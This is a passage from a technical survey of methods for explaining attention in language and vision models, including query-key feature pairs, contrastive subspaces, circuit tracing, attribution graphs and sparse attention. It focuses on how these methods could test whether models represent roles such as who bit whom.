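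Finally, the pairs depend on the choice of dictionary, even though the total score does not. A larger dictionary might split "first name" into men's and women's names, so that one pair becomes two. Wynroe and Sharkey needed 2,400 features when they trained dictionaries on the attention pattern, but about 16,000 to match the pattern equally well when they trained them to reconstruct the queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* avoids this problem by not using a dictionary.

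### When a pair carries a role

A large pair term shows that a match between two tokens helped direct attention. Depending on the features, it may also show who did what. Suppose a text describes a bite and then asks "Who was bitten?", and a head at the end of the question attends to one of the nouns. The table shows where the head would attend with each of three possible key features.

| Key feature | "The dog bit the man" | "The man bit the dog" | "The man was bitten by the dog" |
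|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person | Man | Man | Man |
| Is the noun after the verb | Man | Dog | Dog |
| Is the one bitten | Man | Dog | Man |

All three explain the attention in the first sentence equally well, but only the last follows the role. The role is also not always available at the noun's token. In the passive sentence, "man" comes before the verb, so its token cannot contain the information that he was bitten. The network would have to store the role at a later token, together with information about the man or a reference to him.

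Ge and colleagues give a real example of features that follow order instead of role, from an indirect object identification task in which John gives Mary a bag. They compared the usual prompt, which begins "When Mary and John", with a version that swaps these two names. GPT-2 outputs "Mary" and uses the same heads both times, but the features differ. The key side has a feature for a name after "and" when Mary comes second, and a feature for the first mention of an important name when she comes first. Neither feature represents the recipient of the bag. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one example of each kind.

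The banana pairs show whether a colour suits an object, but they do not show which object plays which role in an event either.

"Aunt Mary Sue" comes closer to a binding, because the "token after Mary" feature connects "Sue" to the name before it. In "Aunt Sue Mary", the corresponding feature would be "token after Sue", at "Mary". But a single key-side feature already encodes this connection before the head computes its score. The query-key pair shows how the model retrieves the connection, which concerns word order rather than who did something to whom.

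Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the applications that interest them most, and their method would suit a role-swap test. An analyst could expand the same head's attention scores for active, passive and role-swapped sentences, find a key feature that follows the role in all of them, and exchange only that feature between the two tokens that carry it. If the query-key feature pair depends on the role, the head's attention and the model's answer should both switch to the other noun.

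## Query-key subspaces found without a feature dictionary

Several methods explain attention without a feature dictionary by looking for the few directions along which a head compares queries with keys. Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the one most relevant to binding in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. The method requires no training, but the researcher has to choose in advance which property to look for.

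### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

To find where a head compares some property, such as an item's place in a list, the method works with the query q at the current token and keys k at earlier ones. It takes four steps:

1. For each query q, choose a key k⁺ that matches it on the property and a key k⁻ that does not. The two keys should otherwise be alike.
2. Average the table qk⁺ᵀ over many examples to get C⁺, and average qk⁻ᵀ to get C⁻. Each entry is the average product of one query entry and one key entry. (The paper calls these covariances, although it doesn't subtract the means.)
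3. Take the difference, ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes ΔC as a sum of terms. Each term pairs one query direction with one key direction and has a strength. Keep the strongest terms until they account for 99% of the squared size of ΔC.

The number of terms kept is the property's rank. Their directions span one subspace for queries and another for keys.

The method works because ΔC is the average of q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, so anything the two keys share cancels. Suppose that queries and keys have just two entries, one for order (+1 for the first item, −1 for the second) and one for the word (+1 for "jam", −1 for "hat"). With q = (o, w), k⁺ = (o, v) and k⁻ = (−o, v), each example contributes

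q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ = [[2, 0], [2ow, 0]]

If order and word vary independently, ow averages to zero and only the top left entry remains. ΔC then has rank 1 and picks out the order entry on both sides. If the queried word were always "jam" when it came first and "hat" when it came second, ow would always be 1, and the query direction would mix order with the word.

A large ΔC does not prove that the head uses the property. ΔC contains the product of every query entry with every key entry, but the score sums only the products of corresponding entries. If order information lay along perpendicular directions in the query and the key, ΔC would reveal it even though it had no effect on the score. Interventions are therefore needed to test whether the head uses the subspaces.

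### A task with known answers

The researchers first trained a single attention head on an artificial task. Each of the 16 items in an example has two codes, which are lists of +1s and −1s, and one of ten labels. A selector has the same two codes as one of the items, but written along different directions. The head has to attend to the matching item and report its label.

The method recovered the true rank of both codes whenever their lengths added up to less than the head dimension, which was 8 or 16. For a code of length three, the projected keys formed the eight corners of a cube, and queries landed on the same corners as the keys they matched.

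To test the subspaces, the researchers swapped the parts of two items' keys that lie in them and left the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping within random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when the two codes took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, since a random subspace of that size contains almost the whole key.

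When the codes were too long to fit, the head represented them in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. The heads still reached 99% accuracy with these codes, so high accuracy does not show that the method has worked. A head in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 dimensions but may compare many properties, and it is not known how often superposition occurs in such heads.

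The head may also compare smaller units than the property a researcher chooses to study. In a version of the experiment with continuous codes that fit in the head, the head compared each coordinate of a code separately. The method still returned the subspace for the whole code, because the researchers had asked about the whole code.

### Order and lexical information in Llama

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They began with heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories had rank 1. Swapping keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one category to another, though not all of it.

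Each of the 3,000 prompts in the binding experiment listed nine items and their boxes, as in "the jam is in box Z", and ended with a question about which box held one of the items. A model could find the box from the item's place in the list or from the word "jam" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use a mix of mechanisms, including these two. Nine of Llama's heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. For these heads, the researchers took queries from the last token and keys from the box letters.

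| Property | Matching key | Non-matching key | Usual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The box at the queried item's place in the list | Boxes at other places | 2 or 3 |
| Lexical | The box of the queried item | The same box in a copy of the prompt that replaces "jam" with another word | 9 or 10 |

The ranks levelled off as the number of items grew, so rank is not just a count of the items. Nine places in the list share two or three dimensions, which suggests that the head stores order as a position along some shape rather than as nine separate labels.

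The lexical comparison is cleaner than the order comparison because only the word changes. In the order comparison, the matching box also holds the queried item. Every prompt asked about the same item, so the matching keys always contained that item's word and the others never did. The subtraction doesn't remove this difference, and one of the two or three order dimensions could reflect it. The researchers reduced the problem by asking about different items in the intervention tests.

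Those tests used 1,000 new prompts. Suppose the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and the question is about the jam. Swapping the order parts of the two keys makes O look like the second box, and swapping the lexical parts makes it look like the jam's box. Either swap alone moved some of the attention from Z to O. Doing both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The heads therefore combine the two kinds of information, as they would if each kind contributed separately to the score.

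### Splitting the score

The same subspaces can show how much each property contributes to a particular score. Let P_order and P_lex be the projections onto the two query subspaces. The researchers split the query into

q_order = P_order q

q_lex = P_lex (q − q_order)

q_rest = q − q_order − q_lex

The dot products of these three parts with a key add up exactly to that key's score. In a published example, the lexical part contributed more than the order part, perhaps only because it has more dimensions. The split also revealed errors that might not show in the final attention weights, such as the order part favouring one wrong box and the lexical part favouring another. A share of the scores remained unexplained.

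If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one is removed first. For example, let q and k both be (1, 0), with (1, 0) as the order direction and (0.8, 0.6) as the lexical direction. Removing the order part first assigns the entire score of 1 to order. Removing the lexical part first assigns 0.64 to lexical content and 0.36 to order. Because the order subspace has the lower rank, the researchers remove it first, so any shared part counts as order.

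The split also divides only the query. The "order" contribution is the order part of the query multiplied by the whole key, so it could include interactions with something in the key other than order. The expansion into dictionary features divides both the query and the key.

### How close this comes to a role-swap test

These interventions do much of what a role-swap test requires. They exchange one kind of information between two tokens, with a prediction of where attention should go and random subspaces as a control. But they measure only attention, so they do not test whether the model's answer reverses.

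*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* uses prompts that exchange the contents of two boxes before asking what one of them contains. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers copied the attention patterns of one group of heads from a prompt in which the boxes appeared in a different order. This raised the logit (the score before softmax) of the object at the newly selected place by 6.79. When the other prompt had the same order but different objects, copying the patterns raised the logit of that prompt's object by only 0.26. The heads therefore select a place rather than carry the object itself.

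Changing the binding information in these heads' queries and keys also redirected attention and changed the output. In Gemma the information was clear in both queries and keys, but in Llama it was mainly in the keys. The contrastive-covariance results were somewhat different, with Llama's queries and keys lining up by order, but this may be because the tasks and heads were different.

A more basic limitation is that the types of boxes and their contents, like those of cities and countries, already reveal their roles, unlike the types of agents and patients. The prompts also contain only one relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) covers several relations, using a subspace of the residual stream instead of queries and keys. The subspace forms a grid, with one cell for each combination of an entity's index and a relation's index. Moving an activation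 to another cell changes which attribute the model predicts. However, a person and a place of residence are also easy to tell apart by type.

A researcher could in principle use the contrastive method to look for agent and patient roles. For the question "Who was bitten?", the matching key would come from the noun naming the one bitten, and the non-matching key from the noun naming the biter. The examples would have to vary role and position separately, as Dawlah and colleagues' sentences do. The researcher would also have to guess which tokens hold the role information.

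The method's main limitation is that users must name the property first. If a head relied on a property nobody had thought of, that property would appear only as an unexplained part of the score. The researchers suggest looking for subspaces without supervision, but this would require separating properties whose ranks are unknown and unequal. Two of the resulting subspaces might also direct attention to the same token, making it hard to tell what each represents.

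### Tracing heads through singular vectors

The head's own weights provide a set of candidate directions that no one has to name. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, apply SVD to the query-key matrix B itself instead of to data about a chosen property. The score becomes

x_tᵀBx_s = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·x_t)(vₖ·x_s)

where each uₖ is a query-side direction, vₖ is its key-side partner and σₖ is the strength of the pair. GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms per head, far fewer than an expansion into pairs of dictionary features.

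For a given score, Franco and Crovella discard as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 12, 9, 5, 2, −1, −2 and −4, the last five sum to zero and are discarded, leaving 12 and 9. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used a single term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many. This is expected if the second head has to compare whole tokens.

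Franco and Crovella use the remaining directions to trace information backward. They measure how much each earlier head wrote along these directions, keep the heads that contributed most, and repeat the procedure for those heads. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to name the recipient. About half of the heads in the most frequent connections belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found (precision 0.52), and they made up about two thirds of that circuit's heads (recall 0.69).

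Some of the extra heads may really contribute to the task, since removing the traced signals usually hurt GPT-2's performance, and strengthening them usually improved it. These edits barely changed the residual stream, which generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with its unedited version.

The method assumes that singular vectors correspond to meaningful features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) prove that if a head detects a single pair of features, and features are spread evenly over all directions, training aligns the head's top singular vectors exactly with that pair.

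Matching singular vectors to features is harder when a head uses several feature pairs, because singular vectors are perpendicular to one another and features need not be. In a small model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, training made the 20 pairs that the head used nearly perpendicular, and they also aligned with the singular vectors. But that model had only one head. In a language model, many heads and MLPs use the same features, which may prevent training from making them perpendicular. The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect, since it shows that a few terms explain an attention score but not that each term is a feature.

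### From ACC to ACC++

Franco and Crovella (2025) defined the tracing causally in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their method, ACC, looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. To avoid the nonlinear softmax, they replaced the attention weight with the difference between the token's score and the average score of the other tokens.

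*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which uses the actual softmax weight. The method treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate signal, ranks the signals by integrated gradients, and removes them one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For models with rotary position encoding, it first rotates the tokens' vectors so that each head still has a single matrix to decompose.

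The resulting circuits have far fewer connections. On the name task, the average fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. But they can leave out necessary parts. If a head attends only when two matches are both present, removing one may push the attention weight below the threshold, and ACC++ will then stop without recording the other. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

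A language model wrote a description of each signal, and another test measured whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples more often than random ones. Descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. This test is weak, because a vague description can pass it.

The most useful result for binding comes from changing the order of the names. The recipient is the second name in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and the first in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups according to this order. The same head copied the recipient's name in both cases, but the signals reaching it at the last token had negative cosine similarity between the two cases.

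In a representative circuit for the first order, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". The circuit for the other order used more general cues about repeated structure. A signal for "recipient" should have stayed the same when the names changed places, so these signals seem to follow the arrangement of the sentence, much like the dictionary features that Ge and colleagues found on this task. Pythia's circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

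### Same-object probes in vision models

A third approach trains a bilinear form on pairs of tokens instead of taking it from a head. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, applied it to vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Their probe estimates the probability that patches x and y belong to the same object as

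sigmoid(xᵀWy + b)

where W is symmetric and has low rank. On DINOv2-Large, a model trained on images without labels, the probe was right 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. Accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP but only 76.3% for MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images, so the ability seems to depend on the training objective.

Li and colleagues also found that the bilinear probe outperformed a linear one, and they infer that the model represents the relation quadratically. That does not follow, because a linear probe would fail even if each patch encoded only which object it belonged to. Suppose every patch of one dog contained the number 1 and every patch of another dog contained −1. Two patches of the same dog would add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different dogs to 0, so no single cutoff on the sum could separate "same" from "different". The product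 would separate them perfectly, because it is 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. A fairer baseline is a probe that first assigns each patch to an object and then compares the assignments, and the bilinear probe outperformed that one too.

The probe's scores correlated only weakly with attention weights, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers. Shuffling the part of the activations that the probe reads among patches lowered performance from 35.1% to 28.2% on a standard measure of how well the model's features separate individual objects. The information in that part therefore matters for separating objects, although Li and colleagues say they have not shown that object binding itself causes the better performance.

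A later study, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), suggests that the probe partly detects nearness and object class. The probe's accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest, mainly because patches in large objects tend to be farther apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. This gap was about twice that of a simple measure of patch similarity, and it remained after matching for distance.

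A probe of this kind gives the same score when x and y are swapped, so even a perfect one would recover groups but not roles. In a picture of a dog biting a man, it could separate the dog's patches from the man's but could not show which was biting.

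## What attribution graphs omit when attention patterns are frozen

Query-key features and subspaces explain one attention score at a time, while an attribution graph traces the steps from a whole prompt to one output token as links between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the version that most later work follows and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because this method freezes the attention pattern, a graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. The reason it attended there may be the main thing to explain when the model answers a question about who did what to whom.

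### Building a graph

Most nodes in the graph are features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The feature's activation function leaves its input unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it.

Simply replacing the MLPs with a transcoder changes the model's behaviour. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. For a graph of one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

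1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation, and treat both as constants from then on.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder.
3. At each layer and token, add a fixed vector equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.

The local model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on this prompt, but may respond differently if anything changes. Its graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the fixed error vectors and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

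With attention and normalisation held constant, only the features' thresholds are nonlinear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s w_st

where a_s is the strength of the source and w_st adds up every linear path from the source's output directions to the target's input direction. A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and put them in a matrix M. The influence of one node on another along all paths is then the corresponding entry of

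M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

### Interactions at the threshold

Interactions arise where several edges lead into a feature with a threshold. A single edge does not represent an interaction, since it is the source's strength times a constant. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the graph contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and each final digit has its own edge to this feature. One graph does not show whether the feature needs both digits or would respond to either, which is the same problem as with a single Jacobian. Ameisen and colleagues could tell only because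 they plotted the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

The threshold also limits what one feature can compute. If a feature's input adds a contribution from each number, then

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature simply adds the contributions of the separate numbers and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs intermediate features, such as one for 6 and 9. The same limit applies to roles. Even if the dictionary has separate features for biters and for those bitten, a feature that simply adds their contributions cannot be active for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" but inactive for both "dog bites dog" and "man bites man".

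Cross-layer features can also hide interactions. In one example, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, but hid the mutual reinforcement.

### The attention weight inside an edge

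Any edge between different tokens passes through at least one attention head. If head h carries it in a single step, its contribution to the edge is

a_s × A_h(t, s) × (e_tᵀ OV_h d_s)

Here d_s is the source's output direction, e_t is the target's input direction, OV_h is the head's OV matrix, and A_h(t, s) is the attention weight from the target's token to the source's. For a longer path, each additional head adds its own attention weight and OV matrix to the product. The full edge is the sum over all paths.

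The OV matrices are model parameters, but the attention weight A_h(t, s) is recorded from one run. In the real model, it depends on features at both tokens. The graph omits this dependence, so it includes the effect of a feature at s through what the head copies to t, but not the effect of features at either token on how strongly the head attends to s.

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes as "NDAG", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

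The usual quality scores do not measure this omission. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved it by 0.04 over a similar transcoder with a fixed number of active features per layer. But the replacement score counts only paths in the graph, and none of these paths run through attention scores, so a graph could score 1 without explaining any head's attention pattern.

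Averaging over many prompts does not help either. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight between two features by

average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

to find connections that matter in ordinary text. This removes many meaningless connections between features that are never active together, but the researchers note that the results depend heavily on co-occurrence, and some very small weights end up with high scores. The measure also covers only connections within one token, so it leaves out attention entirely.

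### "The dog bit the man. Who was bitten?"

Suppose a model answers this question with one head, which attends from the last token to earlier tokens and copies a noun. The features for "dog" and "man" both have strength 1 at their own tokens. A noun that received all of the head's attention would add 10 to that word's score as the answer. The head gives one noun a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

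| Text | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "man" | Edge from "dog" to answer "dog" | Edge from "man" to answer "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| The man bit the dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |

Each graph has a strong edge from the correct noun to the correct answer. The edges differ between the two texts only because the attention weights differ, and the graphs take those weights as given. The graphs would look the same whether the head attends to the noun for the one bitten or to the noun after the verb. In a passive sentence the two rules pick out different nouns, but the graph would still omit the features that determined where the head attended.

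Suppose the head attends more to "man" because a "who was bitten?" feature at the last token matches a "the one bitten" feature at "man". The match adds 2.2 to the attention score for "man", making its weight about nine times that of "dog". Without the question feature, each noun would get a weight of 0.5, both edges would be 5, and the model would favor neither noun. But according to the graph, removing the question feature would leave this head's contribution at 9 for "man" and 1 for "dog".

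An intervention could expose the error only if attention is free to change. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so removing the question feature would not change where the head attends, as the graph predicts. They found that a graph's influence scores predict the effects of removing features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but because attention was fixed, this is weak evidence that the graphs include everything that matters. Running the same edit with attention fixed and then with attention free would show how much of a feature's effect goes through attention patterns.

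### When a role becomes a node

A graph can represent a binding if the network writes the role onto a token. In "the dog bit the man", an early head could copy "bit" to the token "man", where an MLP could combine the two into a feature for a bitten man. This feature would be a node with incoming edges from "bit" and "man". In the swapped text, a feature for a bitten dog would appear at "dog" instead. If the answering head copied this feature and the feature promoted the right word, the graph would contain the whole path from the binding to the answer.

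However, if the head uses the role only to determine where it attends and copies just the word, the role feature has no path to the answer in the graph. Pruning would probably delete its node, because it keeps nodes according to their influence on the answer.

The role could also end up in an error node. The largest transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs with a normalised squared error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. Exchanging two roles may barely change an activation, so a transcoder could leave out role information. For one malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what led Haiku to refuse.

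Graphs normally show only active features, which makes it harder to see why a network did not give a different answer. To study how Haiku recognises names, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and examined features that were active in at least one of them. The same approach would suit two sentences with their roles swapped, since a "bitten dog" feature might be active in only one.

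### Where the developers saw the method fail

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the main part of the computation. They also report that frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts, and give two examples.

The first example is induction. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally", but it does not show that the attention heads attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain this in small attention-only models, so the researchers acknowledge that the graphs might be seen as a step backward here.

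The second is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this mainly to a feature for text that follows "(B)", along with a direct path from the letter. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option and proved crucial in interventions.

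### Head loadings and checkpoints

To repair the graphs, an analyst has to find which attention heads carry an edge before explaining where they attend. Finding the heads is difficult when the two features are many layers apart. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or bypass them all, so there are 13 options per layer. Over ten layers, that makes about 138 billion combinations, not counting the choice of tokens along the way.

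Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The features act as checkpoints, so no edge can pass through more than one head in succession. The part of an edge that head h carries, which they call its head loading, is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ OV_h v_s) A_h(t, s)

where v_s and v_t are the two features' directions. The formula uses the target's own direction and strength because an SAE's encoder is not part of a replacement model.

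For example, suppose the two strengths are 2 and 3, and two heads each have a copying coefficient of 0.5. If their attention weights are 0.8 and 0.1, their loadings are 2.4 and 0.3. The first head contributes most of the edge only because its attention weight is larger. The analyst can then expand that head's attention score into pairs of query and key features.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, head loadings showed two stages. A small set of heads carries "Sally" from its first mention to the last token. Before that, other heads carry "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it becomes a "last token was Aunt" feature. Many edges connect those two tokens, but nearly all the strong ones pass through the same few heads, so the analyst has only a few attention scores to explain.

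With checkpointing, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, because SAE features, unlike transcoder features, do not replace the MLP's nonlinearity. The graph therefore has to use gradients for the MLP part of each edge, and these may hold only for the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues accept the risk that some of these edges are hard to interpret. They also tried two alternatives that put features on the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

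### What the repaired graph shows about multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find a fairly small group of heads behind Haiku's answer "B". Part of these heads' attention score comes from the constant on the query side paired with "correct answer" features on the key side, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They do so more strongly when features at the last token indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due.

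To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the key side at option B. In two other versions of the test, they also strengthened those features at option A or option C. They say the resulting changes in Haiku's answer validate the mechanism. The features that direct attention are thus part of the explanation, which the first graph could not provide.

To bind the answer to its letter, the model must represent both that 1945 is correct and that 1945 goes with "B". Steering the "correct answer" features tests only the first. To test the second, one could swap the letters of two options and check which features follow the letter and which follow the year. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that information about "B" might move to the token "1945", or that a binding ID of the kind Feng and Steinhardt describe might link the two.

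The origin of the "correct answer" features is also unclear. They seem to combine features at "1945" that represent the year the war ended with features from the question about the end of the war. But error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not determine how the model combines them. This step checks whether the year fits the question, so the graph explains how Haiku uses the result of this check but not how it computes that result.

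### Transcoders that span several tokens

One alternative is to give the movement between tokens its own features. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe multi-token transcoders, whose features have an encoder at one token and a decoder at another. In between, each feature moves according to a fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns:

strength at t = Σ_s [Σ_h c_h A_h(t, s)] a(s)

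Here a(s) is the feature's strength at the source token, and c_h, which can be negative, measures how much the feature relies on head h. One feature found this way tracks negative sentiment that is about to be reversed, and its output changes sign at the reversal.

The researchers trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. When they allowed each feature only one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features were harder to interpret. They regard this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread across several heads.

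A multi-token transcoder makes it clearer what information moved and which heads moved it. But it takes the attention weights A_h(t, s) from the original model, so it cannot explain them. For the question about the bite, it might have a feature for copying a noun into an answer, but it still wouldn't explain why the model copied "man".

Jermyn and colleagues therefore also tried to reconstruct attention patterns from paired features, with each query feature interacting only with its matching key feature. About a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and some were quite specific, such as one for repeated surnames. However, the method did not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features.

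### Replacing attention as well as MLPs

Complete replacement models combine transcoders with Lorsa's small attention heads. He et al. first tried this on a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear attribution graph for induction, but the model was too simple to show much else.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built the version for Qwen3-1.7B, whose graphs list the feature pairs that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of the Neuronpedia website could generate such graphs.

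This is close to what we need for the question about the bite. If the head that retrieved "man" matched a feature of the question with a feature for the one bitten, the pair could appear in the list. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the replacement matches Qwen, so it is hard to judge how well such a list would describe the original model.

### Training attention to be sparse

Another approach changes the language model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. Each gate is open with probability sigmoid(q·k), where q and k are the query and key. A closed gate stops the head from copying anything between those tokens. Further training closes as many gates as possible while holding the model's prediction loss near a chosen target.

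| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after sparse training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended with a loss within 0.01 of the target. In GPT-2, most tokens attend to nothing in a given head. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original.

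The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. They measured a head's contribution to an edge by blocking the head and seeing how much of the edge disappeared. On average, reaching 90% of the total contribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Analyzing a graph took minutes instead of hours because closed connections cannot contribute.

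This measure keeps the transcoders' linear edges and does not require listing every path, but the heads' contributions can overlap. Suppose an edge of weight 6 consists of a path contributing 2 through one head, a path contributing 1 through another, and a path contributing 3 through both. Blocking the first head removes 5 and blocking the second removes 4, for a total of 9, because the path through both heads is counted twice. Head loadings do not have this problem, because no checkpointed edge runs through two heads in a row.

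Sparse training makes the remaining attention practical to explain, but does not explain it by itself. For the prompt about the opposite of "large", the researchers had only five connections to examine, compared with more than forty heads in the original GPT-2. The main drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model. The original GPT-2 may solve the task differently even if the two models perform similarly, and its 61 heads may do something that the retrained model's 9 cannot.

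### Tracing attention and MLPs with one rule

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace attention scores without training anything. They start by observing that attention and MLPs both calculate selection scores, apply a nonlinear function to them, and use the results to weight a set of output vectors. In attention the function is softmax and the vectors come from earlier tokens. In an MLP the function acts on each neuron and the vectors are the neurons' output weights.

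The UNPACK method works backward from the answer. At each component, it divides the credit among the output vectors, then among the earlier components that raised the corresponding selection scores. For an attention head, credit can pass to whatever influenced the key, query or value. Freezing attention in an attribution graph amounts to following only the value.

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts from the indirect object identification task. UNPACK's best version gave the correct name the most credit of any token on 97% of prompts when credit could pass through keys, queries and values, and on 21% when it could pass only through keys. Much of that gap comes from the start-of-text token; without it, the figures are 98% and 58%.

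This comparison does not show how much frozen attention misses, because the version limited to keys also leaves out the values, through which a head copies a name. Chen and colleagues did not include a version limited to values, which would be the right comparison.

Starting from individual heads provides better evidence. In the known circuit for indirect object identification, S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. UNPACK ranked an S-inhibition head as the top influence on those queries in the typical case, and found at least one in every case. It also recovered the circuit's two other main connections, one through keys and one through values, in at least 95% of cases. A graph with frozen attention would omit the influences on queries and keys.

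UNPACK has a different limitation for binding, which is that its units are whole heads and MLPs. It could show that an earlier head influenced the query at the end of "Who was bitten?" but not whether that head supplied a role or a position. By default, it also splits credit equally among keys, queries and values, so the paths don't show which of the three mattered most. The researchers applied it to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but only for the same naming task.

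### The open-source tool

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that generates attribution graphs for open models. It calculates the edges between transcoder features, error nodes, input tokens and outputs, displays the graph, and lets users set features to chosen values to test the graph. According to Lin and colleagues, as of April 2026 it also accepts per-layer transcoders with a TopK rule and can load features from a user's own computer.

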